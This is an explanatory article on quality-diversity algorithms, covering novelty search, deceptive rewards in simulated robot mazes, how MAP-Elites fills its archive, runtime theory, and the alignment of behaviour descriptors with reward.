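# Quality-diversity search in deceptive environments: covering the space without maximising reward

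## Deceptive rewards and the search for novelty

Quality-diversity algorithms return a collection of solutions that differ in kind, each as good as the search could make it, whereas most optimisation methods return only the best solution they found. They grew out of evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that imitates natural selection. Much of their early use was in robotics, where a machine with many gaits can switch to another after damage. The idea behind them came from an odd finding in 2008 that, on some problems, a search that ignores the score reaches a high-scoring solution far more often than one that pursues it.

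In a control problem, the goal is to find a policy, a rule that chooses an agent's next action from what the agent observes. Here the agent is usually a simulated robot and the policy is a small neural network. The robot follows its policy for a fixed time, called an episode, and the total reward it collects is the policy's return, usually called "fitness" in work on evolution. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of policies, often a few hundred. It runs each for an episode, picks the better ones as parents (selection), copies them with small random changes to the network (mutation), and drops weak policies to make room for the copies. Standard reinforcement learning typically adjusts the parameters of a single policy in whatever direction raises the return. Both are forms of reward-seeking search because return alone determines which changes they keep.

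A search that maximises reward can stop too early at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a much better policy exists elsewhere.

### A reward that points the wrong way

A reward is deceptive when following small improvements in it leads away from the best policy. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate the problem with a Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart is the most direct move towards freedom, but it doesn't work. The way out starts with pushing them together, which looks like a step back. Similarly, a stepping stone is a policy that has a low return but is only a small change away from a much better one. Reward-seeking search tends to discard stepping stones because their returns are low.

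The standard example is a maze. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, gave a simulated robot 400 time steps to drive from a start point to a goal. Six rangefinders measure the distance to the nearest wall in six directions, and four radar sensors work as a compass towards the goal. A neural network turns these readings into two commands, one for turning and one for speed. The robot has no map, so this is not a route-planning exercise: the search has to find a network that can steer through the maze on local readings. Fitness depends only on where the robot stands when time runs out:

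f = b − d

where d is the straight-line distance from the robot to the goal and b is a constant (300 in the experiments) that keeps the score positive.

This reward would work well in an open field, where every step towards the goal raises it, but walls make it misleading. The mazes contain dead ends close to the goal, while the true route passes through places further away. Suppose a dead end finishes 40 units from the goal and the first bend of the true route lies 150 units away. A robot stuck in the dead end scores 260, while one that has rounded the first bend scores 150, so selection discards the robot on the true route. After some generations, the population consists largely of robots that reliably reach the dead end.

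In evolutionary computation, "deception" had an older, narrower meaning from David Goldberg's 1987 work, that good partial solutions combine into a bad whole. Lehman and Stanley broadened the term to cover any problem where a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. Taken literally, this definition includes every hard problem, whatever makes it hard. It therefore takes a further argument to show that the maze is hard because of its reward and not, say, because steering is difficult.

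In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2013) kept the walls, the robot and the evolutionary algorithm the same and changed only the reward. They marked the true route with invisible waypoints, and a robot earned one point for each waypoint it reached plus a fraction for approaching the next. With this reward, fitness-based search solved the harder of the two original mazes after an average of 26,954 evaluations, where an evaluation is one policy run for one episode. With straight-line distance as the reward, it solved the same maze in only 4 of 30 runs. This shows that the robot could learn the steering the maze required. However, whoever places the waypoints must already know the route, and in most problems of interest nobody does.

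### Selecting for difference

Lehman and Stanley removed fitness from selection altogether. Their method, novelty search, is an evolutionary algorithm that selects policies for behaving differently from earlier ones. It compares behaviours using a summary called a behaviour descriptor, which for the maze was the robot's final position, given as two numbers. Two robots stuck in the same corner count as nearly identical, whatever routes they took. A robot that never leaves the start and one that reaches the goal count as very different, but neither counts as better.

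The novelty score of a policy x is its average distance to the k nearest behaviours on record:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest neighbours of x in descriptor space, and dist measures the distance between two descriptors. In the maze, this is the distance between two end points (the 2011 experiments squared it). With k = 3, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 units from its nearest predecessors scores 3. One that stops in an empty corridor, 30, 40 and 50 units from its nearest predecessors, scores 40 and is much more likely to become a parent. The experiments used k = 15.

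The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of past behaviours. A policy enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold, which began at 3.0. The threshold fell by 5 per cent when 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry and rose by 20 per cent when more than four entries arrived in that time. Any other policy had a 0.1 per cent chance of entering. The archive is meant to stop the population from returning to behaviours it left long ago and being rewarded for them again. *BR-NS* (2021), a paper on novelty search without an archive, calls this failure "cycling" and warns that a badly chosen limit on the archive's size can cause it. But when Lehman and Stanley capped the archive at 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, novelty search still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, at about the usual speed.

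Unlike the archive that quality-diversity algorithms keep, this one records where the search has been. The search adds an entry when its behaviour is new, and does not replace that entry if it later finds a better policy with the same behaviour.

Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why novelty search is more than a slow way of trying everything. First, although infinitely many networks exist, a great many of them drive the robot to the same spot, so the space of behaviours is far smaller than the space of policies. Second, once robots have crashed in all the easy places, they can only end somewhere new by steering better. This second reason holds only while there are walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, so that a robot could keep reaching new places by wandering off into empty space, novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs. Fitness-based search did no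 better, succeeding in 2.

### The maze experiments

The original experiments compared three versions of NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small networks and adds nodes and connections. One version selected by fitness, one by novelty, and one by a random number, as a control. The versions were otherwise identical, with a population of 250, a limit of 250,000 evaluations per run, and 40 runs per version on each maze. A robot solved the maze if it finished within five units of the goal.

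Fitness-based search and novelty search both solved the medium maze in every run, but fitness-based search took about three times as many evaluations, 56,334 on average against 18,274. Random selection solved it in 21 of 40 runs. The route through the hard maze crosses areas of much lower fitness. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, after 35,109 evaluations on average. Fitness-based search solved it in 3 runs and random selection in 4, so the reward guided the search no better than random selection did. In plots of the robots' final positions, fitness-based runs cluster around the dead ends, while novelty runs spread over the whole floor.

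Later experiments by other researchers support the result. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis rebuilt both mazes in *Surprise Search* (2016) and found that novelty search solved the hard one in 48 of 50 runs. In a larger test, reported in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), they ran each method 100 times with a limit of 75,000 evaluations, less than a third of the original allowance, and novelty search solved the hard maze in 93 runs. Fitness-based search quickly reached a score of about 260 and stayed there, which is the score of a robot that stops in a dead end about 40 units from the goal. The tighter limit hurt it on the medium maze too, where it failed in 29 of 100 runs.

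The 2017 experiments added two mazes with longer and more winding routes, and raised the limit to 250,000 evaluations. Novelty search solved them in 85 and 48 runs of 100; fitness-based search never solved either. (Surprise search, the method that these papers introduce, selects policies for departing from a forecast of where the population will go next. It solved the hard maze and the two longer ones in 99, 99 and 67 runs.)

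All four of those mazes were designed to deceive a reward-seeking search, so the margins on them can't be assumed to be typical. Gravina and colleagues also randomly generated 60 mazes and ran each method 50 times on each, and here novelty search had only a modest advantage. It had more successes than fitness-based search in 40 per cent of the mazes and fewer in 15 per cent, and the two tied in the rest. Averaged over all the runs, novelty search needed 76,225 evaluations and fitness-based search needed 84,398.

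Novelty search keeps a population varied, which is an old remedy for local optima, but the kind of variety matters because networks with different wiring can still behave the same way. NEAT protects networks with unusual structure, yet it failed on the hard maze. Lehman, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2013) tested this directly in *Effective Diversity Maintenance In Deceptive Domains* and found that rewarding difference in behaviour helped in the maze, while rewarding genetic difference did not.

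Mazes remain a common test. *BEACON* (2024), which uses statistical models to choose which policy to try next, compares novelty-seeking methods with a reward-driven optimiser on a deceptive maze. Only its own novelty-seeking method solved the maze in every repetition. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) still treats maze navigation as the field's representative benchmark.

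### What goes missing without reward

Novelty search ignores how well a policy performs. This does little harm in a maze, where the goal is a place and the descriptor records places, so a search that keeps finding new places will eventually reach the goal. However, nothing pushes the search to improve a solution once it has found one. *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) makes the more general point that novelty search cannot exploit the rewards it finds.

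A reward that misleads early in a search can still carry useful information, as experiments on two-legged walking show. The second experiment in Lehman and Stanley's 2011 paper used a simulated two-legged robot whose fitness grew with the distance it covered in 15 seconds. This reward is somewhat deceptive because early on it favours robots that fall a long way forwards over robots that swing their legs usefully but topple. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for fitness-based search. But when Lehman and colleagues returned to two-legged walking in 2013, the best method was to select for fitness and novelty together.

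The loss is far greater when the descriptor has nothing to do with performance. In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures together. They described each creature by its height, mass and number of active joints, and measured fitness by how far it travelled. Selecting only for new body shapes produced a wide range of bodies, but typically none could move properly, because a body can have a new shape without being able to move.

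The obvious repair is to select for both novelty and distance travelled, but this favours body shapes that are better suited to moving. If every creature competes with every other on distance, those shapes win, and the search devotes most of its effort to them. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, describe this as bringing a strong convergent force back into the search. That may help if the aim is one excellent solution, but it hinders a search for a good example of every kind.

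Lehman and Stanley instead made the competition local. The algorithm already finds each creature's 15 nearest neighbours to compute its novelty, so it can also count how many of them the creature outperforms. That count, from 0 to 15, replaces distance travelled as the measure of quality. A tall, thin creature that hobbles two metres scores 15 if its tall, thin neighbours all manage only one. A squat creature that runs ten metres scores 0 if all its neighbours run twelve. Selection then favours creatures that are new, good for their kind, or some of both.

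"Evolving a Diversity of Virtual Creatures Through Novelty Search and Local Competition" (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compared fitness alone, novelty alone, novelty with global competition, and novelty with local competition, with 15 runs of each. Novelty with global competition produced the single best traveller. Novelty with local competition did no better than fitness alone on that measure, and novelty alone was worst. Novelty alone and novelty with local competition produced the widest spread of body shapes, and fitness alone the narrowest. The most telling measure divided the space of body shapes into bins and compared the best creature in each bin with the best that any run had ever found there. Novelty with local competition beat all the others on that measure. A typical run of it ended with worm-like, one-legged and four-legged movers in the same population, whereas earlier systems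 needed many separate runs to get such a range.

Those figures show that, with a fixed population, improving poor body shapes takes effort away from the best one and lowers the record distance. Lehman and Stanley thought the tradeoff worthwhile for artificial life, where variety is much of the interest, but it is less clearly worthwhile for someone who needs one good policy.

Pugh, Soros and Stanley count novelty search with local competition as the original quality-diversity algorithm. Its neighbourhoods shift as the population moves, so a creature's rivals may change from one generation to the next. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, instead divides the descriptor space into fixed cells in advance and keeps the best policy found in each.

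## How MAP-Elites fills its archive

MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites) requires the user to define a score for each policy, a behaviour descriptor, and a division of the descriptor's range into cells. If the descriptor is a maze robot's final position, the cells are squares of floor, and the algorithm looks for the best policy that ends in each square. Nobody knows in advance which network will drive the robot to a particular square, so the algorithm can't target one directly. It can only alter the networks it already has and test where the new ones take the robot.

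### The loop

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, give the default version as a short piece of pseudocode, which comes down to these steps:

1. Create an empty archive. Generate a batch of random policies and put each one through steps 4 to 6.
2. Pick one of the filled cells at random, all with equal chance, and take its elite (the best policy found so far for that cell) as the parent.
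3. Copy the parent and change the copy slightly, usually by adding a small random number to every weight in the network.
4. Run the new policy for one episode and record its return and its descriptor.
5. Look up the cell that the descriptor falls in.
6. If the cell is empty, store the new policy there. If the cell has an elite, replace it when the new policy has a higher return. Otherwise discard the new policy.
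7. Go back to step 2 until the evaluations run out.

The return matters only when two policies land in the same cell in step 6. MAP-Elites does not use it to choose parents.

In a small example, a robot moves on a square floor, 300 units on each side, divided into nine cells of 100 by 100. It starts near the middle of the bottom edge, and the goal is at (150, 280), in the top middle cell. Walls close the centre cell on every side except the bottom, so it is a dead end just short of the goal. The route to the goal goes up the right-hand column and enters the top middle cell from the side. The return is again 300 minus the straight-line distance to the goal.

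| Evaluation | Parent | New policy | Final position | Cell | Return | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (random) | A | (150, 60) | bottom middle | 80 | cell empty: stores A |
| 2 | A | B | (150, 180) | centre | 200 | cell empty: stores B |
| 3 | B | C | (150, 190) | centre | 210 | beats B: replaces B with C |
| 4 | A | D | (270, 55) | bottom right | 45 | cell empty: stores D |
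| 5 | C | E | (150, 170) | centre | 190 | worse than C: discards E |
| 6 | D | F | (240, 160) | middle right | 150 | cell empty: stores F |

After six evaluations the archive holds A, C, D and F, and five cells are still empty. A hill climber, which keeps a single policy and replaces it only when a modified copy scores higher, would hold C, with a return of 210, from the third evaluation onwards. It would reject D, the worst policy in the table, so it would never produce F, which is a modified copy of D. Even a robot that got from F's position to (230, 220), in the top right cell, would score only 200. On this route the return passes 210 only when the robot comes within 90 units of the goal.

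### Why the archive keeps spreading

D survives because its cell was empty, and once stored it is as likely to become a parent as C. This holds for every weak policy that reaches a new cell. A filled cell never becomes empty again, since the algorithm removes an elite only to replace it with a better one. Novelty search has no such guarantee, because its population leaves old regions behind. Mouret and Clune argue that MAP-Elites cannot cycle because it has no separate population. Its bookkeeping also takes little computation. It checks one cell for each policy, while novelty search must find the policy's nearest neighbours.

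Mouret and Clune looked for stepping stones in one of their experiments. The policies were small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina", and the descriptor was a network's total connection cost and its modularity. Most elites came from a parent in a nearby part of the map, and none in the sample came from a parent more than halfway across it. But the full ancestries of four elites passed through distant regions before reaching their final cells, and all four went back to the same random network. A search limited to the area around the final cell would have missed those routes.

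In the same experiment, MAP-Elites filled the most of the map. Random sampling came second, ahead of both a standard evolutionary algorithm and novelty search with local competition. Mouret and Clune suggest that MAP-Elites beat random sampling because it can work its way to the corners of the map cell by cell, whereas random sampling will almost never hit a corner if most random networks land in the middle. They published the paper as an early draft with preliminary data and planned to redo all the experiments, so the ranking is less secure than the mechanism.

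A rough calculation shows how long this creeping takes. Suppose the cells form a single corridor, so that only the newest of k filled cells can reach the next one, and a mutated copy of its elite lands there with probability p. The algorithm picks the right parent with probability 1/k, so each evaluation succeeds with probability p/k and the average wait is k/p evaluations. Starting from one filled cell, the time to fill m cells is the sum of these waits:

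(1 + 2 + … + (m − 1)) / p = m(m − 1) / (2p)

For 100 cells and p = 0.01, this gives 495,000 evaluations, most of them on parents that can't extend the corridor. A search that always selected the newest cell would need only 99/0.01 = 9,900. If another 100 filled cells lie in dead-end side passages from the start, every wait grows by 100/p, and the total rises to 1,485,000.

The total stays finite. A hill climber in the dead end needs one mutation that carries it past all the low-return cells at once. If ten such cells lie in the way, and crossing them together is as unlikely as ten separate successes with probability 0.01 each, its chance per try is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 1 in 10²⁰, so in practice it stays in the dead end.

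The corridor is close to a worst case, because a real floor usually offers many ways forward. In *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) ran MAP-Elites in a maze of 1,000 by 1,000 units with many open paths, dividing the robot's possible final positions into 5,041 cells. After 200,000 evaluations, a typical run had filled 72 per cent of them, or about 3,630. Under the corridor formula, filling that many cells would take 6.6 million evaluations even if every mutation of the right parent succeeded.

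The calculation depends on several assumptions, and any of them can fail.

Some cells stay empty because their descriptor values are impossible, such as a final position inside a wall or a combination of height and weight that no robot could physically have. Mouret and Clune add that the search may also fail to find a policy for a cell even when one exists.

Small mutations must change behaviour by moderate amounts. If most mutated networks behave exactly like their parents or crash at once, p is close to zero and the formula is not reassuring.

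The descriptor must be bounded. A MAP-Elites archive with an endless supply of easy cells would have the same problem as novelty search in the hard maze with two outer walls removed, because the number of filled cells, k, would keep growing and useful parents would be selected less and less often. A fixed grid prevents this, but as Mouret and Clune point out, the algorithm then can't add kinds of cell that were missing from the original descriptor space.

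MAP-Elites also makes the less obvious assumption that the elite of a cell is a good parent. The first policy to reach a cell may be better placed to go further than a later one with a higher return. Suppose one large cell covers both sides of a wall, with a dead end on one side and the true corridor on the other. A policy that leads the robot into the corridor enters the archive first. A policy that leads it into the dead end then replaces the first because it finishes closer to the goal, and the archive loses its only policy that reaches the corridor. Deceptive reward can therefore still mislead the search within a single cell.

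### What theorists have proved

Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, proved a version of the corridor estimate. Each solution is a string of n bits, and a mutation flips each bit with a probability of about 1/n. The descriptor is the number of ones in the string, so the archive is a row of n + 1 cells. They showed that the expected time to fill every cell grows no faster than n² log n, up to a constant factor. For strings of 100 bits and a mutation rate of 1/n, their proof bounds this time at about 285,000 evaluations.

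Their argument uses the corridor sum, with p changing from cell to cell. Moving from a string with i ones to one with i − 1 ones takes one flip of any of the i ones, so progress is fast in the middle of the row and slow near the ends. The bound holds for every reward function, however deceptive, because an empty cell accepts any string. A textbook example of a deceptive function is Trap, where the reward rises with the number of ones, except that the string with no ones has the highest reward. A hill climber reaches the string of all ones and must then flip every bit at once to reach the best string. MAP-Elites fills the row from end to end and finds the best string within the same O(n² log n) time.

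This guarantee depends on the descriptor. Bossek and Sudholt warn that if someone swaps the meaning of zero and one for some bits, the reward no longer depends on the number of ones alone and the proof fails. More generally, finding any solution for a cell can take far less time than finding the best one. About 10²⁹ strings of 100 bits have exactly fifty ones, and all of them share one cell. If the reward favours only one of those strings and gives no hint about where it is, the search will fill the cell almost immediately but may take exponentially long to find that string.

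They also proved that coarser cells can make filling slower, because of the same problem that affects the cell straddling a wall. Suppose each cell covers ten consecutive counts, and the reward is the number of ones. The elite of the second cell, which covers strings with 10 to 19 ones, will soon be a string with 19. To reach the first cell from there, a mutation must flip ten ones to zero at once. With 99 bits, the chance of that is less than one in a thousand trillion per try. In general, the time grows exponentially with the width of the cells, so merging cells to fill the archive sooner may slow it down instead.

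*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) examines whether the archive helps to find a single good solution faster than a search for reward would. It compares MAP-Elites with the (µ+1)-EA, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps µ solutions, mutates a copy of one chosen at random, and replaces the worst solution with the copy if the copy is better. Both algorithms use the same mutation and the same number of random starting solutions, and µ equals the number of cells in the archive. The only remaining difference is that a copy competes with the occupant of its own cell in MAP-Elites and with the whole population in the (µ+1)-EA.

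One of their two problem classes is set cover, where the task is to choose the cheapest collection of sets that together contain every element. A small instance of their construction has ten elements and eleven sets. One set contains all ten elements and costs 2,048. Each of the other ten contains a different single element and costs 1. The best solution is to take the ten cheap sets, which cost 10 in total. A population that has settled on the expensive set can't reach this solution in small steps, because dropping the expensive set leaves every element uncovered and adding a cheap set only raises the cost. It has to change all eleven choices in one mutation.

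MAP-Elites uses the number of covered elements as its descriptor. The cell for zero elements ends up with the empty collection, the cell for one element holds one low-cost set, and so on up to the cell for ten elements, where the collection of ten low-cost sets replaces the high-cost set. For any set cover problem with m elements, Qian and colleagues prove that MAP-Elites finds a cover costing at most ln m + 1 times the minimum in expected polynomial time. On the trap instance, the (µ+1)-EA needs exponential expected time to find a cover costing less than 2^(m+1)/m times the minimum (about 205 times for ten elements).

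The other class is the problem of choosing at most k items from n when an extra item never lowers the total value and adds less the more items the collection already has. With the number of chosen items as the descriptor, MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value in O(n²(log n + k)) expected evaluations. The theorem also covers functions whose returns diminish only approximately, with a weaker guarantee. On one instance, the (µ+1)-EA needs exponential expected time to reach much more than half the best possible value.

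These theorems are the clearest demonstration that an archive can beat a population at pure optimisation, but the negative half is weaker than it sounds. It shows that the (µ+1)-EA's average running time is exponential, but very rare runs account for that average. In the proof, the chance that the whole population turns into copies of the trap solution is exponentially small, and the average is still exponential because the wait after that is even more extreme. A typical run might do well, and the proof would not work if the algorithm restarted now and then. The positive half is solid, though in both problems MAP-Elites succeeds by imitating the well-known greedy method, which starts with nothing and keeps adding the most useful item, with the descriptor providing the intermediate steps.

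*Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (Dang, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) also applies the loop to a problem closer to a maze, finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network. Each cell stands for one pair of start and end points and holds the shortest path found so far between them. The archive begins with all the single links, and mutation lengthens or shortens a path at its ends. With n points, at most Δ links at any point, and shortest paths of at most ℓ links, the expected time to make every cell optimal is O(n²Δ · max(ℓ, log n)), which is O(n⁴) in the worst case.

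Joining two stored paths end to end speeds this up. If the algorithm joins random pairs of paths, the bound falls to roughly n^3.5, or about n^3.25 with a more careful analysis. If it only tries to join paths that meet, the bound falls to O(n³ log n). Dang and colleagues do not try to beat ordinary shortest-path algorithms, which already solve the problem efficiently. Their proof relies on every section of a shortest path being a shortest path itself, so the best path in each cell is always the right one to build on for the next. Neural network policies are not guaranteed to have this property, which is the main reason the proofs do not carry over to a robot in a maze.

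### Archives without a grid

A grid becomes impractical when the descriptor has more than a few numbers, because each one multiplies the number of cells. Vassiliades and colleagues described their maze robot by points along its path as well as its final position. Ten numbers with three divisions each gave 59,049 cells, and twenty numbers with two divisions each gave over a million. At fifty numbers, the table of cells alone would have needed 4,096 terabytes of memory.

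CVT-MAP-Elites, an alternative to the grid, fixes the number of cells in advance and spreads them evenly. Before the search starts, the program scatters many random points over the descriptor space and groups them into, say, 5,000 clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes the centre of a cell, and a new policy belongs to the cell with the nearest centre. The name comes from "centroidal Voronoi tessellation", the mathematical term for such a division. The rest of the loop stays the same. With final position as the descriptor, this version filled 73 per cent of its cells, much like the grid. With a descriptor of twenty numbers, it filled 40 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for the grid.

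The number of cells also determines how strongly MAP-Elites selects for reward. Vassiliades and colleagues note that with a single cell, it becomes a hill climber. With a million cells, almost every new policy lands in an empty cell, so policies rarely compete. In their tests on a six-legged walking robot, the speed of the best gait on the undamaged robot varied little between 10 and 10,000 cells but was clearly lower with 100,000.

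Both versions require knowing the limits of the descriptor space beforehand. An unstructured archive avoids this by storing policies wherever they fall and measuring distances between their descriptors, as novelty search does. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017) treats the grid and the unstructured archive as interchangeable containers for the same kind of search. Usually, a policy competes only with stored policies within a set distance, which the user still has to choose.

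*Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) removes the distance threshold too. It scores each policy by its average distance to the three nearest policies with an equal or higher return, then keeps the top scorers up to a fixed capacity. A mediocre policy therefore scores well if it is far from better ones, but almost nothing if three of them are close by. Policies compete locally without borders between regions. However, a filled region is no longer guaranteed to stay filled, because a new policy anywhere can push out the lowest scorer somewhere else.

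### Better mutations and longer survival

The loop's speed depends heavily on p, the chance that a changed copy lands somewhere useful, and p depends on how the copy is changed. The standard method adds random noise to every weight. Many implementations also shift the copy by a random amount along the line between its parent and a second elite, on the theory that successful networks resemble one another and the directions in which they differ are worth exploring.

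Hutchinson, Herrmann and Smith (2026), in *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, added crossover as a third component. They built half of the offspring by copying alternating stretches of weights from two altered parents. They tested four combinations on three simulated walking and running robots, using networks of about 19,000 weights, an archive of 1,024 cells, and 20 runs of about a million evaluations for each combination.

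On the hardest body to control, a two-legged walker, noise alone filled 66 per cent of the cells. Adding shifts along the line raised this to 79 per cent, and adding crossover as well raised it to 81 per cent. Adding crossover also raised the QD-score, the sum of the elites' returns over all cells, by 11 per cent. The gain was 5 per cent on a running robot, where nearly every method filled the archive, and too small to distinguish from chance on a hopping robot. Crossover without the line shifts did much worse on the walker, so it works as a supplement to them.

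On the walker, the version with crossover was behind the version without it early in the run and pulled ahead only late. Hutchinson and colleagues think that exchanging stretches of network helps only once the archive contains good ones. The experiments used ordinary locomotion tasks, so they do not show whether crossover would help a search get past a deceptive dead end.

The corridor estimate suggests that choosing parents non-uniformly could also improve the search. If only the newest cell is useful, favouring it would speed up the search by a factor of fifty in the 100-cell example. However, Mouret and Clune tried several such rules, including favouring cells with empty neighbours, and none did better than uniform choice in preliminary experiments.

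*From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues, 2026) examined the question in much more detail, using Dominated Novelty Search on a simulated robot arm, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant" described by its final position. It separated whether a new policy entered the archive from whether it was still there 1,000 generations later, a distinction that a grid tends to blur. Only about 4 to 13 per cent of new policies entered, depending on the task.

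Factors that predict a new policy will enter the archive often also predict that it will not survive there. The clearest case is lineage depth, the number of generations between a policy and its random ancestor. Parents with short lineages tended to produce offspring that entered the archive, but the offspring that survived tended to come from parents with long lineages. On the ant, with the smallest archive of 256 places, a parent whose offspring survived had the deeper lineage in about 60 per cent of comparisons with a parent whose offspring did not. This rose to about 70 per cent with 4,096 places, where new policies replace old ones less often.

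Calamita and colleagues then used these signals to choose parents on the ant, but none improved on uniform choice. Favouring long lineages, favouring them more weakly, and favouring short ones all gave results within its normal variation between runs. Mildly favouring parents with a high return also matched it. Strongly favouring high returns lowered the QD-score by 44 per cent with 1,024 places and by 64 per cent with 4,096. The best return hardly changed, but the archive covered about half of the ant's floor instead of almost all of it. They did not test a rule that favours the frontier, so a better rule may still exist, but a strong preference for reward in step 2 limits the spread that step 6 makes possible.

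## Behaviour descriptors and how well they line up with reward

In MAP-Elites, the descriptor determines which policies share a cell and compete, so it also determines which stepping stones survive.

In the deceptive maze, a robot in the dead end scores 260 and a robot at the first bend of the true route scores 150. Suppose robots P and Q both face north for most of the episode. P drives up the corridor with the dead end, while Q drives up the next corridor and stops at the bend. A third robot, R, also finishes in the dead end but circles on the way, facing east, south and west. If the descriptor is the final position, P and R compete for one cell and Q has another to itself. If the descriptor is the direction the robot faces, P and Q compete for one cell, and P takes it because it scores 110 points more. The archive then loses its only robot on the true route and keeps R as another way of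 reaching the dead end.

### What makes a descriptor aligned

In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley call a descriptor aligned to the extent that finding new behaviours also tends to lead to higher returns. Alignment can't be measured exactly before a search, but they say that with an aligned descriptor, each behaviour usually has only a narrow range of returns, and neighbouring behaviours usually have similar best returns.

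In the maze, the return depends only on the distance from the robot's final position to the goal, so each final position has exactly one return, and the returns of two positions ten units apart differ by at most ten points. These properties depend on the reward as much as on the descriptor. If the reward also depended on what the robot did on the way, or in what order, one final position could have many returns.

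The two properties are useful signs, but they don't guarantee that a descriptor will help. Distance to the goal would have both, since each value would have exactly one return and neighbouring values would have nearly the same return. But its cells would be rings around the goal, which have the same fault as the cell that straddles a wall. Robots heading for the dead end would soon fill every ring from the start to 40 units from the goal. A robot at the first bend, 150 units from the goal, would then land in an occupied ring and be kept only if it happened to stop slightly closer to the goal than the elite there.

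Pugh, Soros and Stanley also suggest a practical test that would catch this case, which is to run novelty search with the candidate descriptor alone and check that it does better than a search for fitness. This requires a set of full runs before the real search begins.

### Final position against direction of travel

The main experiment compared an aligned descriptor, the robot's final position, with an unaligned one. The unaligned descriptor split the episode into five equal parts and recorded whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west in each, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible patterns. A user might well want one good robot for every pattern, as a collection of different ways to drive through the same maze, but robots can produce all 1,024 patterns without ever reaching the goal.

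The robots resembled those in the earlier mazes, except that they moved at a constant speed and the network only steered. There were three mazes, each with several routes to the goal:

- The small maze encloses the start in a trap. Beyond the trap the floor is open, and the robot has time for long detours.
- The asymmetric gauntlet has four legs, each a chain of smaller mazes about as hard as the small one. The legs differ, so some routes are easier than others. The time limit is too tight for a robot to wander into a dead end and still reach the goal.
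- The symmetric gauntlet follows the same plan, but its legs are near mirror images, so no route is easy. It proved the hardest of the three.

The experiment had fifteen treatments. One was NEAT selecting for fitness alone. Ten came from running five methods (novelty search, novelty search with local competition, MAP-Elites, and two variants of MAP-Elites) with each of the two descriptors. One variant prefers novel elites as parents. The other keeps a second policy in each cell, so a policy that loses to the elite still has a 30 per cent chance of staying in the archive. The last four treatments used both descriptors at once. Each treatment had 20 runs on each maze, 900 runs in all. Each run had 250,000 evaluations on the small maze and a million on the gauntlets.

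On the gauntlets, Pugh, Soros and Stanley measured how far the search had got along each leg, up to a total of 400 for solving all four. On every maze, they also computed a QD-score over the 1,024 direction patterns, whichever descriptor the search had used, because they assumed that the user wanted that kind of variety. The best robot for each pattern contributed up to 1,000 points, so a perfect score on the small maze was 1,024,000. These points were based on the driving distance to the goal around the walls, while the searches could use only the deceptive straight-line distance.

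All fifteen treatments solved the small maze in every run. With direction as its descriptor, MAP-Elites usually scored between 950,000 and a million, so for almost every pattern it found a robot that reached the goal or came close. But three of its 20 runs scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. In all three the grid was full, but many of the elites were robots that only drove around inside the trap at the start. In the worst run, cells averaged about 411 points.

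The good runs show that nearly every direction pattern can reach the goal in this maze, so neighbouring patterns have similar best returns. But the returns within a cell vary widely. A robot can face north, then east, then south either inside or outside the trap, so a single cell covers almost everything from a trapped robot to a successful one. Once all the cells are full, a new policy can enter only by beating an elite, and the trapped robot often scores better on straight-line distance. The archive then works much like 1,024 hill climbers running side by side, although a changed copy of one cell's policy can still land in another cell and improve it.

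Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015), in *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*, had already found that unaligned descriptors slowed the search on the small maze. On both of the harder gauntlets, all five methods that used direction alone made significantly less progress than plain fitness-based search. Of these, only the MAP-Elites variant with two policies per cell reached the goal on the symmetric gauntlet, and it found two solutions in 20 runs. Every treatment that used final position, alone or alongside direction, made significantly more progress than fitness-based search.

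These comparisons used simple t-tests with no correction for the number of comparisons, so a lone significant result is weak evidence. The evidence that final position beat fitness is strong (p < 0.001). The evidence that direction did worse than fitness is weaker (p < 0.05), but direction did worse for all five methods on both mazes. This is probably because searches based on direction use most of their evaluations on robots that face new ways without getting any further.

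Selecting for difference is therefore not enough to escape a deceptive reward. Novelty search solved the earlier mazes because its descriptor was the final position. When the descriptor was direction instead, it did worse than reward-seeking search.

The QD-scores changed with difficulty too. On the small maze, novelty search with local competition did very well when it used direction, while the searches that used final position collected fewer good patterns. On the asymmetric gauntlet, the two descriptors gave similar scores. On the symmetric gauntlet, the searches that used final position scored significantly higher, even though the score counted direction patterns, which those searches did not use. Their robots got further, and the points gained from this outweighed any loss of variety.

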